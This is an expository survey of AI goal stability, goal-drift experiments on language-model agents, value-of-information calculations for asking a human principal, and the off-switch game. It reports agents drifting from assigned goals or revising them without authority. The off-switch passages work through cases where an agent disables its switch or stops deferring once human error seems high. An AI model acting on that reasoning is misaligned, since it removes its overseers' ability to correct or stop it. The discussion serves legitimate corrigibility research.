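Omohundro's argument starts with an agent that already has a fixed final goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) asks why anyone should expect that. Writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, commonly assumes that the system has one final goal, that nothing inside the system ever modifies it, and that an outermost process (a "wrapper") chooses which abilities to use to pursue that goal. The system's skill at a task comes from these abilities. For example, it plays chess well because it has a routine for winning at chess, and an outer goal of making paperclips adds nothing to its play.

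nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with such a wrapper would protect its goal, but says that this doesn't explain how the wrapper would arise. Humans have powerful general abilities without one, and our goals often change, sometimes with our approval. The question matters for safety because an agent without the wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, whereas an agent with it would be very hard to align.

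Rob Bensinger, replying to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, thinks that goals may start out unstable but will tend to settle, because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and the werewolf both want a stable goal, but they disagree about whose it should be. Human Alice wants to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. The two might instead agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, since otherwise one will keep turning a switch on and the other will keep turning it off.

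That explains how a fixed goal could arise, but the goal that ends up fixed might be the werewolf's, which should worry whoever assigned the original one. The process also works only if each version of the agent can foresee the others and bind them. For example, a help-desk agent that starts every shift with no memory of the last can't make a deal with the version that works the next shift.

Another reply, by Quintin Pope, rejects the idea of a single goal. He thinks learning systems have many values, which depend on the situation and change as the systems meet new situations. When existing values give poor guidance in a new area, the system may adopt another value for that area while keeping it from dominating elsewhere. For example, someone with ordinary moral rules might try using classical utilitarianism to choose between charities, then refine, restrict or abandon it where it conflicts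 with a rule such as "don't steal". If Pope is right, adding a value can serve the values a system already has, which is a much broader exception to step 2 than any of Omohundro's.

A third commenter warns that an agent without a fixed goal isn't necessarily safe, because a mind that keeps changing what it pursues will still want most of the things that are useful for almost any goal. A later reviewer expects any pull towards a fixed outer goal to be tiny compared with the pull towards goals that humans specify, because training data so strongly influence what a system learns. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strong that pull is, and nobody in the discussion measures it.

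### Reasoning towards a different goal

Language-model agents might also change their goals by thinking about them. Developers train these agents to reason about subgoals, and it makes sense to ask what larger goal a subgoal serves. An agent writing a report may ask why the user needs the report. It could then ask why it does what users request at all, and there is no sharp line between the two questions. The agent can't look up the answer, because training left its most general goals implicit in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But it has a practical reason to work the answer out, since an agent that misunderstands its goal is less likely to achieve it. To do this, it may consider imaginary situations far from anything in its training, where its conclusions are hard to predict. If it has lasting memory, one such conclusion could affect everything it does afterwards.

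One reason to expect an agent's goals to stay fixed is that thinking about a goal doesn't amount to changing it. You can wonder whether you would be better off without thirst and still be thirsty. Instruction-following may be similarly persistent, because developers have trained models heavily for it. Hunger strikers are a partial counterexample, because they stay hungry but act on a goal they adopted by reflection. Training on long tasks also penalises agents that switch goals midway, because they fail the task. But the same training rewards agents for interpreting instructions intelligently, and it only has to suppress goal-switching in situations that come up during training. Developers could also monitor an agent's written reasoning for second thoughts about its goals, as long as that reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour.

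The evidence so far is mostly anecdotes about long conversations in which a model announces new goals, and the model may just be playing a role. The argument is therefore more a reason to run experiments than to expect the outcome. There is still an unusual difficulty here, because the manager can tell the help-desk agent what she wants, but there may be nobody who can correct the agent if it reaches a bad answer about what its own goal really is.

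### Telling revision from drift

A change is easier to classify as revision or drift if we know whether the agent had a reason before it changed course, whether someone entitled to change the objective made or approved the change, and whether the agent recorded it where its principal would look. If no decision explains the change, it is goal drift. If the agent had a reason but no authority, the change is an unauthorised revision. A legitimate revision that nobody recorded is still a revision, but the principal will struggle to tell it from drift.

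Suppose the agent writing the quarterly report finds a file showing that the company's financial year ends in June, switches to fiscal quarters, and notes this at the top of the report. It had a reason for the switch and left a record of it. Only the user is entitled to choose the kind of quarter, but the agent is interpreting her request rather than overruling it, and she can reverse the choice if she reads the note. The switch seems acceptable when the work is easy to redo.

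A reason that the agent wrote down before a change is much better evidence of a decision than an explanation given afterwards. Suppose the help-desk agent's replies get shorter over a month, and when the manager asks why, the agent answers that short replies close tickets sooner. This may be true and still not be why the replies got shorter, because language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

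The questions can also miss a problem that builds up over many changes. The manager might approve ten small changes, each with a recorded reason, and end up with a service that solves nobody's problems. Each change passes on its own, so she also needs to compare the current arrangement with her original objective from time to time, not just with last week's version.

### Experiments on goal drift

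Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a language-model agent that managed a simulated investment firm's portfolio. The agent's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each quarter, which was one step of the simulation, the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suited the assigned goal and the rest suited a competing one, such as maximising profit.

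In one condition, the agent came under pressure for 30 quarters. It received news of competitors doing better, emails from unhappy staff and stakeholders, and distracting technical questions. No message directly told it to change its goal, but once it acted against the goal, it received news stories praising the new direction. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, and the drift score was how much lower that share was with pressure than without it. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs with different random seeds and counted a higher share under pressure as zero drift.

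All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

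Some of that improvement may have come from clearer instructions. Telling an agent to maximise profits leaves open whether the firm cares about pollution, so an agent that bought cleaner stocks after many worried emails may have been guessing at the intended objective. The higher scores under the profit goal are consistent with this, but a bias towards environmental goals would explain them equally well.

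In another condition, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue the other goal temporarily, for instance by making profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal. The instructions authorised this return in advance, so the agent only had to notice when it was due. Because an agent could fail by doing nothing, the researchers added a score for the unsuitable stocks it failed to sell. An agent with 40% unsuitable stocks in its final portfolio, compared with 5% in a normal run, would score 0.35. Agents drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer. The researchers also found evidence that agents become more likely to repeat earlier patterns as their history grows. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the hardest condition.

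Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, every model showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over for 10 steps after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30. The newer models received the original goal and GPT-4o-mini's whole history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

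In a similar takeover after a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within 10 steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. The successors' behaviour had some basis, since a long run of consistent decisions is some evidence that someone changed the policy. But the history contained no decision to change it, and the prompt still stated the original goal. If agents recorded authorised revisions, a successor could treat an unexplained change in the history as a probable mistake.

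How often an agent followed its system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift. When Menon and colleagues gave agents a user message that contradicted the prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it readily inherited drift. Resistance to pressure also didn't guarantee that an agent would accept a legitimate change, since some models kept to the old goal after the experimenters rewrote the prompt.

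The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to treat the most severe cases first. In this setting, most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recovered fully. But the score counts every pair of patients in the wrong order under the assigned rule, so an agent that moved a dying uninsured patient to the front would score as drifting. If it had decided to do so for a good reason, it should have told the hospital instead of quietly reordering the queue, but it wouldn't have drifted. Arike and colleagues say they measure behaviour and make no claims about what goes on inside the agent. Such scores therefore combine drift with unauthorised revision. The tests also offered only two goals at a time, with a fairly clear right answer, and the main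 takeover test used a single drifted history.

### Losing a goal and losing track of what it refers to

Arjmandi (2026) argues in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* that drift combines two different failures. In commitment drift, the agent loses the goal, as when a help-desk agent forgets it was getting a login fault fixed. In binding drift, the agent keeps the goal but connects it to the wrong thing, such as a fault in the wrong product. Commitment drift would need a record of the goal outside the model that the agent keeps returning to, while binding drift would need each goal displayed next to the thing it concerns.

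Arjmandi built an agent in which each remedy could be switched off separately and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. Ordinary program code stored the agent's beliefs and plans, and the language model could only propose changes. When he switched off the plan store, the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while binding errors stayed at zero. Switching off the binding remedy changed neither figure, because the program code already checked which object each action hit.

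This is weak evidence for the split. Without the store, the agent had no live plan to follow, so Arjmandi compared its actions with a hidden plan that the full system would have made. The agent never saw that plan, so its departures from it are unsurprising. The result came from one game with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the store yielded no abandonment score. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs. The distinction is still useful for diagnosis, but the experiment produced only one of the two failures.

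### Steering agents

Another remedy is to have a second model monitor the first. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, define drift as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. In one example, an agent answering a question finds the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches on the same film. Their steering agent works somewhat like IRMA's filter override. After each update, it makes a yes-or-no judgement, which takes little compute, about whether to step in. It reasons at length and writes an intervention only if the answer is likely to be yes.

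To train the steering agent, the researchers paused tasks partway through, tried several interventions at each point, and compared the final results with those of not intervening. On seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained steering agent improved performance by 1.84 points. The trained one improved it by 6.66 points with an average of 0.93 interventions per task, and by 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible.

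These figures measure task performance, not drift. Shen and colleagues trained the quick judgement to find moments when an intervention would change the result, for better or worse, and an agent may need help at such a moment without having drifted. Some of the gain could come from good advice on hard questions. The steering agent also takes the overall goal as given, so it can't detect a mistake in that goal. Supervision doesn't always help, either. In a system of agents with five different roles, the trained version raised performance by 5.34 points, but the untrained one lowered it.

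## What it is worth to ask about the objective

The help-desk agent can't tell from the ticket count what its manager wants, so it would have to ask her, and every question takes some of her time. The agent can use decision theory to judge whether a question is worth her time, by comparing what it can expect to achieve with the answer and without it.

### When uncertainty about the objective changes nothing

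An agent that has no way to learn more about its reward function can ignore its uncertainty. It can average the reward functions it considers possible, weighting each by its probability, and then pursue the average as if it were certain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this by adapting a result from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). If J_R(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect under the reward function R, and R̄ is the average reward function, then

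E[J_R(π)] = J_R̄(π).

The total is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both.

In the backlog example, fast work averages 0.8 per step and careful work averages 0.6. An agent certain of those two figures would behave the same as one that assigns probability 0.9 to the manager wanting closed tickets and 0.1 to her wanting solved problems. Uncertainty about the objective therefore isn't enough to make an agent careful, and the robot that drove around the lava also had to be risk-averse.

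An agent that considers only average reward ignores risk completely, which Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) warn can lead to overly aggressive and unsafe policies. The average is an especially poor guide when a mistake is irreversible. The usual alternative is to choose the policy that does best under the worst reward function the agent considers possible. At the help desk, that policy is careful work, which earns at least 0.6, while fast work could earn −1. But the agent would still choose careful work if it were 99.9% sure that the manager wanted closed tickets, and it would then give up an expected 0.4 on every step.

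Averaging also stops working once the agent can ask and then do whatever the answer recommends. An agent that averages first sees no benefit in asking, because an answer can't change the average it has already committed to. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that the best policy for an agent that can learn chooses actions partly for the information they will bring. Such an agent has to plan for changes in its own beliefs as well as in the world. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) notes that exact planning of this kind takes a lot of computation, because the set of beliefs the agent could reach is often large or infinite, so in practice agents approximate.

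### The value of an answer

With a single truthful question, the calculation is short. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what the agent expects to earn if it learns the right reading before it acts, minus what it expects to earn from its best choice without knowing. If r(a) is the uncertain reward for action a,

EVPI = E[max r(a)] − max E[r(a)],

where each maximum is over the available actions. In the first term the agent learns the reward and then chooses, and in the second it has to choose on the averages.

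An agent that knows what the manager wants works fast if she wants closed tickets and carefully if she wants solved problems. It expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 per step. Without knowing what she wants, it does best by working fast, and expects 0.80 per step. Her answer is therefore worth 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16 per step.

Suppose that asking a question reduces the agent's total reward by 4. The answer adds 0.16 per remaining step, so the agent should ask only if at least 25 steps remain (4 ÷ 0.16 = 25). If it asks at the start of the 100 steps, it gains 16 and loses 4, for a net gain of 12. If it waits until halfway, the net gain is only 4. An agent that is going to ask should therefore do so immediately, unless it might learn the answer anyway by waiting, as the agent with the quarterly report could have by opening the next file.

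More generally, let p be the probability that the manager wants solved problems. Fast work then has an expected value of 1 − 2p, while careful work is still worth 0.6, so the agent prefers fast work up to p = 0.2. The answer is worth 1.6p per step up to that point and 0.4 − 0.4p per step beyond it.

| p | Best choice without asking | Value of the answer per step | Steps needed to cover a cost of 4 |
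|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 0 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.05 | Fast | 0.08 | 50 |
| 0.1 | Fast | 0.16 | 25 |
| 0.2 | Either | 0.32 | 13 |
| 0.5 | Careful | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | Careful | 0.04 | 100 |
| 1 | Careful | 0 | Never worthwhile |

The figures 1.6 and 0.4 are the losses per step from the earlier regret table, so the value of the answer is the regret the agent expects from its best guess.

Asking is most valuable at p = 0.2, even though the agent is least sure what the manager wants at p = 0.5. The agent has no reason to prefer either way of working at 0.2, so the answer is most useful there. At 0.5, careful work is already a fairly safe choice, because little is lost if it turns out to be wrong.

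### Paying to see the reward

In the backlog example, one truthful answer settles everything. More often, an agent can only find out how good particular actions were, one at a time and with some noise. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments but pays doctors £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments looks tiny. At some point, evaluating another patient isn't worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit model doesn't include that cost because it assumes the agent sees each reward for free.

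*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) studies an agent that chooses an action at each step and decides whether to pay a fee, c, to see the reward. The reward counts towards the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it. The help-desk agent would be in this position if it could find out whether a reply had solved a customer's problem only by having someone phone the customer.

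Several standard methods of exploration fail here. An optimistic agent assumes that actions it knows little about are good and plans accordingly. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and plans as if that world were real. As Schulze and Evans point out, both agents plan for a world they treat as known, where there is no reason to ask to see a reward. Simple trial-and-error learning fails too, because taking an action and asking to see its reward always scores c less than taking the same action without asking, so the agent learns not to ask and then stops learning.

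The value of asking also depends on which rewards the agent asks about. Schulze and Evans describe two small environments. In one, the agent follows a single path and chooses between two actions only at the end. It can't avoid the rewards along the path, so it should ask only about the final choice. In the other, it chooses between two long paths at the start, so the rewards all along both paths bear on its decision. Like the agent on the single path, the help-desk agent has no reason to ask how much the manager values closing notes if every ticket must have one.

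An agent can also ask too little if it values each observation separately. Suppose reply A solves 60% of complaints, while reply B solves either 40% or 70%, and the agent assigns probability 0.3 to the higher figure. B's average is 49%, so the agent prefers A. Seeing B succeed once raises its average to about 53%, which is still below A's, so the observation seems worthless. The agent would need to see three successes in a row to switch. But knowing B's true rate would raise the expected share of complaints solved by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 30 complaints over 1,000 customers. Krueger and colleagues conclude that an agent has to consider the value of a series of observations, because an agent that looks only one step ahead tends to stop asking too soon.

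### Why the loss grows as T^(2/3)

A rough calculation shows how much an agent should pay for information over a job of T steps. If it buys N observations, it pays cN. Its estimates of the rewards are then off by something like 1/√N, so the action it settles on may be worse than the best one by about that much on every step. With K as a constant that depends on how noisy the rewards are and how many actions there are, the total loss is about

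cN + KT/√N.

More observations increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the minimum at N = (KT/2c)^(2/3), where the total loss is about 1.9 × c^(1/3) × (KT)^(2/3).

With K and c both equal to 1, a job of 1,000 steps needs 63 observations and loses about 189, while a job of 8,000 steps needs 252 and loses about 756. The second job is eight times as long but its loss is only four times as large, so the loss per step falls by half. In an ordinary bandit, where the worst-case loss grows roughly as √T, the loss would be only about 2.8 times as large.

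The two rates differ because a fee for each observation increases the loss from comparing nearly equal actions. An agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse action loses Δ, so the comparison loses about 1/Δ in total. When the agent must pay a fee c for each observation, however small the difference, the comparison costs about c/Δ². If the agent instead picks an action without comparing, it loses at most TΔ over T steps. The hardest problems are those where comparing and guessing lose about the same amount. In an ordinary bandit, this happens when Δ is about 1/√T, for a loss of about √T. With fees, it happens when Δ is about (c/T)^(1/3), for a loss of about c^(1/3)T^(2/3). If the fee is 1 and the job has 10,000 steps, that difference is about 0.05. An agent that is confident its options differ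 by much less than this should pick one and stop paying for observations.

### What researchers have proved and tested

Krueger and colleagues took the T^(2/3) rate from existing theory on learning with incomplete feedback. They also observed that when each query carries a penalty, the best strategy in a bandit is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't query at one step knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use what it might learn, so it has even less reason to query.

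Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule for deciding when an agent should stop paying for observations. The agent estimates how many observations it would take to bring its second-best option level with the best, and keeps paying only while their total cost is less than some multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 steps with fees of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the other methods but was more reliable across different fees. In tasks where actions also changed the agent's situation, methods based on the value of information did well when many rewards were unavoidable. In another environment, these methods paid for too many observations, and never paying did remarkably well when the fee was high. They caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

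Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no algorithm can have a worst-case loss that grows more slowly than c^(1/3)T^(2/3). The rough calculation above follows their proof that a simple algorithm, which buys a fixed number of observations and then stops, achieves this rate. They also proposed a more flexible rule, under which the agent pays if

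(steps left) × (reduction in the largest loss per step it might be suffering) ≥ c.

This resembles the help-desk calculation, in which the agent multiplies the value of an answer per step by the number of steps left. Here, though, the agent uses an upper limit on its loss instead of an expected value, so it doesn't need to assign probabilities to the possible rewards.

In tests with two actions, neither Tucker and colleagues' rule nor Krueger and colleagues' rule was always better. Krueger and colleagues' rule stopped observing sooner but was much more likely to settle on the wrong action, which mattered more when the job was long or the actions differed greatly. Tucker and colleagues also tested their rule on data from Yahoo's front page, where the agent chose which article to show. Their rule did as well as a model that had learned from all the data with no penalty for observing it. The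 algorithm with a fixed number of observations did poorly because it made more than it needed.

*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves a more general form of the point about stopping for good. For any strategy that spreads its observations over the job, there is another that makes them all at the start, then repeats a single action and does at least as well on average. The proof moves the paid steps to the beginning, which makes no difference if the rewards don't change over time. The paper also lets the fee vary between actions, so that an agent can learn about an expensive action from cheaper ones that resemble it. On power plant data, with random fees between 1 and 5, its two algorithms beat Tucker and colleagues' at every job length tested. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older algorithms, which assume a single fee and had to treat every action as if it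 had the highest one.

The T^(2/3) rate describes the worst case, in which the gap between the actions shrinks as the job gets longer. Schur and colleagues show that if the gaps are fixed, the loss grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T. For example, if one reply solves 50% of complaints and another solves 70%, the agent needs a certain number of phone calls to tell them apart, and a longer job adds few more.

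Seldin and colleagues introduced a related problem in 2014, in which the agent can also pay to see what other actions would have earned. The help-desk agent could then ask the manager to score a careful reply it had drafted but not sent. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) analyses this problem alongside others with a T^(2/3) rate, and *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends it to cases where the best action depends on the situation.

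### When to stop asking about preferences

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that shows a person two or more ways of doing a task and asks which they prefer, because people often find it easier to compare options than to rate one. The robot scores each possible question by how many bits of information it expects to gain, minus a penalty for the person's effort. It asks the question with the highest score and stops when every score is negative. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best time to stop if the aim is to maximise information minus the penalty.

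The method also takes into account that people can't answer some questions reliably. A self-driving car learning how fast to merge could halve the range of possible speeds by asking whether its passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, but the passenger couldn't tell the difference. An earlier method looked for questions whose answers were hard to predict, so it would rate a choice between two identical options as highly as any other question. Bıyık and colleagues' method gives that choice no value, because the answer would reveal nothing about what the person wants.

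An agent can gain a lot of information without gaining much reward. In the backlog example, a truthful answer provides 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.72 bits at p = 0.2. If the agent asks only when it expects to gain more than 0.8 bits, it will ask at 0.5 but not at 0.2, even though the answer is worth more reward at 0.2 (0.32 per step) than at 0.5 (0.20 per step). This rule also ignores how many steps remain, unless the designer includes that in the threshold. It is better suited to a robot learning preferences for later use than to one halfway through a job.

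Looking only one question ahead is less of a problem when we measure a question's expected information in bits than it was with reply B, where the first observation seemed worthless and only a series of them had any value. If each answer depends only on the question and the person's preferences, earlier answers can't, on average, make a later one more informative.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) applies a similar idea to training language models on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Its algorithm asks for a preference only when it is uncertain enough about the answer. If the best response always beats the others by some minimum margin, neither the loss nor the number of questions has to keep growing with the length of training. In an experiment, a practical version asked for about half as many preferences as the standard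 method, trained the model on its own predictions for the remaining pairs, and scored 0.35% higher on a set of benchmarks. The paper counts questions separately from losses, so someone still has to decide how much improvement in the model justifies another question.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) combines information and reward in one score for each possible observation. The agent multiplies the information the observation would provide about something relevant to the task by a weight, then subtracts the regret it expects from the outcome. In a simulated environmental monitoring task, this method reduced the risk of bad decisions by up to 39% compared with a simpler approach. The weight sets how much reward the agent will give up for a bit of information. Calculating the value of an answer directly in reward, as in the help-desk example, avoids this weight but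 takes more computation in larger problems.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The value of 0.16 per step holds only if the manager answers truthfully and knows what she wants. Suppose that her answer is right only 90% of the time, whichever kind of work she wants. An answer of "solved problems" then raises the probability that she wants solved problems from 0.1 to 0.5, which is enough to make the agent work carefully. But half of those answers are wrong, and the value of asking falls to about 0.11 per step, so the agent needs 38 steps instead of 25 to make up for the loss from asking. If her answers are right less than about 69% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because neither answer would change what the agent does.

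The agent's probabilities also have to be reasonable. If it is 99% sure that the manager wants closed tickets, it values her answer at 0.016 per step, or 1.6 over the whole job. That is less than the 4 it would lose by asking, so it won't ask. An overconfident agent therefore sees little reason to ask. Overconfidence weakens the case for deferring in the same way in the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine will let a person turn it off.

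The calculation also requires a complete list of what the manager might want. Perhaps she wants one large customer's tickets dealt with before a contract renewal. If the agent offers her a choice between closed tickets and solved problems, she may pick whichever is closer to what she wants. The agent then becomes certain of something false and calculates that further questions are worth nothing. An open question such as "What is this backlog work for?" might reveal the missing possibility, but the agent can't use the formula to value learning something it assigns no probability.

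The cost of a question may also be uncertain. If it is 4 on a quiet day and 20 on a busy one, asking at the start gains 12 or loses 4, and the agent may not know which kind of day the manager is having. Krueger and colleagues suggest letting the person set the cost as circumstances change. Their model assumes the person replies immediately. If the manager takes 10 steps to reply and the agent keeps working fast in the meantime, the answer is worth 1.6 less.

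Finally, the manager has to keep wanting the same thing. If she changes her mind 20 steps after answering, the agent has gained an expected 3.2 from her answer, less than the 4 it lost by asking, and from then on it may be confidently doing the wrong kind of work. The proof that an agent can ask all its questions at the start also fails, because it assumes the rewards don't change.

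## Uncertainty about the objective and deference to people

The manager may want to stop the help-desk agent even when it hasn't asked her anything. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, as Omohundro argued. An agent that is unsure what she wants may have a reason to let her stop it, because her decision is evidence about the intended objective. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down, and one line of research tries to produce this behaviour solely from the agent's uncertainty about its objective.

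### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It has three possible moves:

- It can act at once, by disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing her. The payoff is U.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.
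- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players have the same payoff, because the robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility. The game is therefore a simple assistance game, in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's objective, but the machine must infer it from the person's behaviour. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares the machine to someone who must maximise a utility function that its author has sealed in an envelope.

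Suppose the help-desk agent is considering closing every ticket older than 90 days. If the manager considers those tickets dead, closing them is worth 10. If she still wants them answered, closing them is worth −20. The agent assigns probability 0.7 to the tickets being dead, so acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. If it waits, and the manager always decides correctly, she lets it close the tickets if they are dead and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

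The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[payoff from waiting] − max{E[U], 0}.

Here Δ is 7 − 1 = 6. With a rational human, Δ can never be negative. If U is positive, she lets the robot go ahead, so waiting gives the same result as acting and a better one than switching off. If U is negative, she prevents the loss, so waiting gives the same result as switching off and a better one than acting. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better on average if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Δ is the value of perfect information about whether to act.

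The argument requires the human to choose according to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two, so the robot would have no reason to preserve its off switch.

### How certainty and human error weaken the incentive

As the agent becomes more confident, it gains less by waiting. At a probability of 0.99 that the tickets are dead, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect manager is worth 9.9. Waiting is still better by 0.2, but if the delay itself reduces the value by more than that, the agent should act.

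Human error can remove the agent's incentive to wait for the manager, even if the delay does no harm. Suppose she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whichever decision is right. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, the expected payoff from waiting is 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.05 × (−20), or about 9.4, compared with 9.7 from acting immediately. An agent that maximises her expected payoff would therefore act without waiting for her decision.

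| Probability that the tickets are dead | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no errors | Value of waiting, 5% errors | Error rate above which the agent should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.35 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 0.97 | 9.10 | 9.70 | 9.19 | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 9.70 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 0.2% |

With a 5% error rate, the agent should stop waiting once its probability passes about 0.974. At 0.99, nearly all the loss comes from the manager stopping closures she would have wanted.

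Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A manager who wrongly stopped a good closure 5% of the time would wrongly allow the bad one only about 0.3% of the time. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

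Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections did not depend on U, and the term before it is the gain from their dependence on U. With a rational human and μ = 1, the incentive Δ is about 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.08 when σ is 1, and 0.004 when σ is 0.5, so each halving of the uncertainty removes much more than half of the incentive.

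Sometimes an agent is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the child an off switch. In their simulations, designing the robot to be less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

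### Listening without deferring

Even a very small error rate in a person's answers can be enough to make an AI agent stop deferring to them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers are perfectly reliable, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance she approves the booking, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. But if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, whether because Rob mishears her, she lies, or she is wrong about what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking.

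Alice's answer doesn't have negative value. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding freely is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. The value-of-information formula applies to an agent that can weigh an answer and overrule it, whereas an agent that defers has to accept the answer. Rob therefore has no reason to avoid listening to Alice, but his listening does little for her if he ignores what she says.

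Neth also questions whether an agent will always want to learn. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. An agent may also refuse information if it uses ranges of probabilities instead of single figures, or if it isn't sure it will update correctly. Realistic agents have reason to doubt their updating, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

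These exceptions undermine a proof that agents will always defer, but they don't show how often deference would fail. An agent that nearly always updates correctly might refuse information only when it has little to gain. Misleading answers seem the more serious problem in practice, because people's error rates are often higher than 1% or 2%.

### When the human and the agent know different things

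Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an agent that has some code for deleting a user's files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of her operating system. She knows which version she has, and the agent knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

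| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide based on her version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

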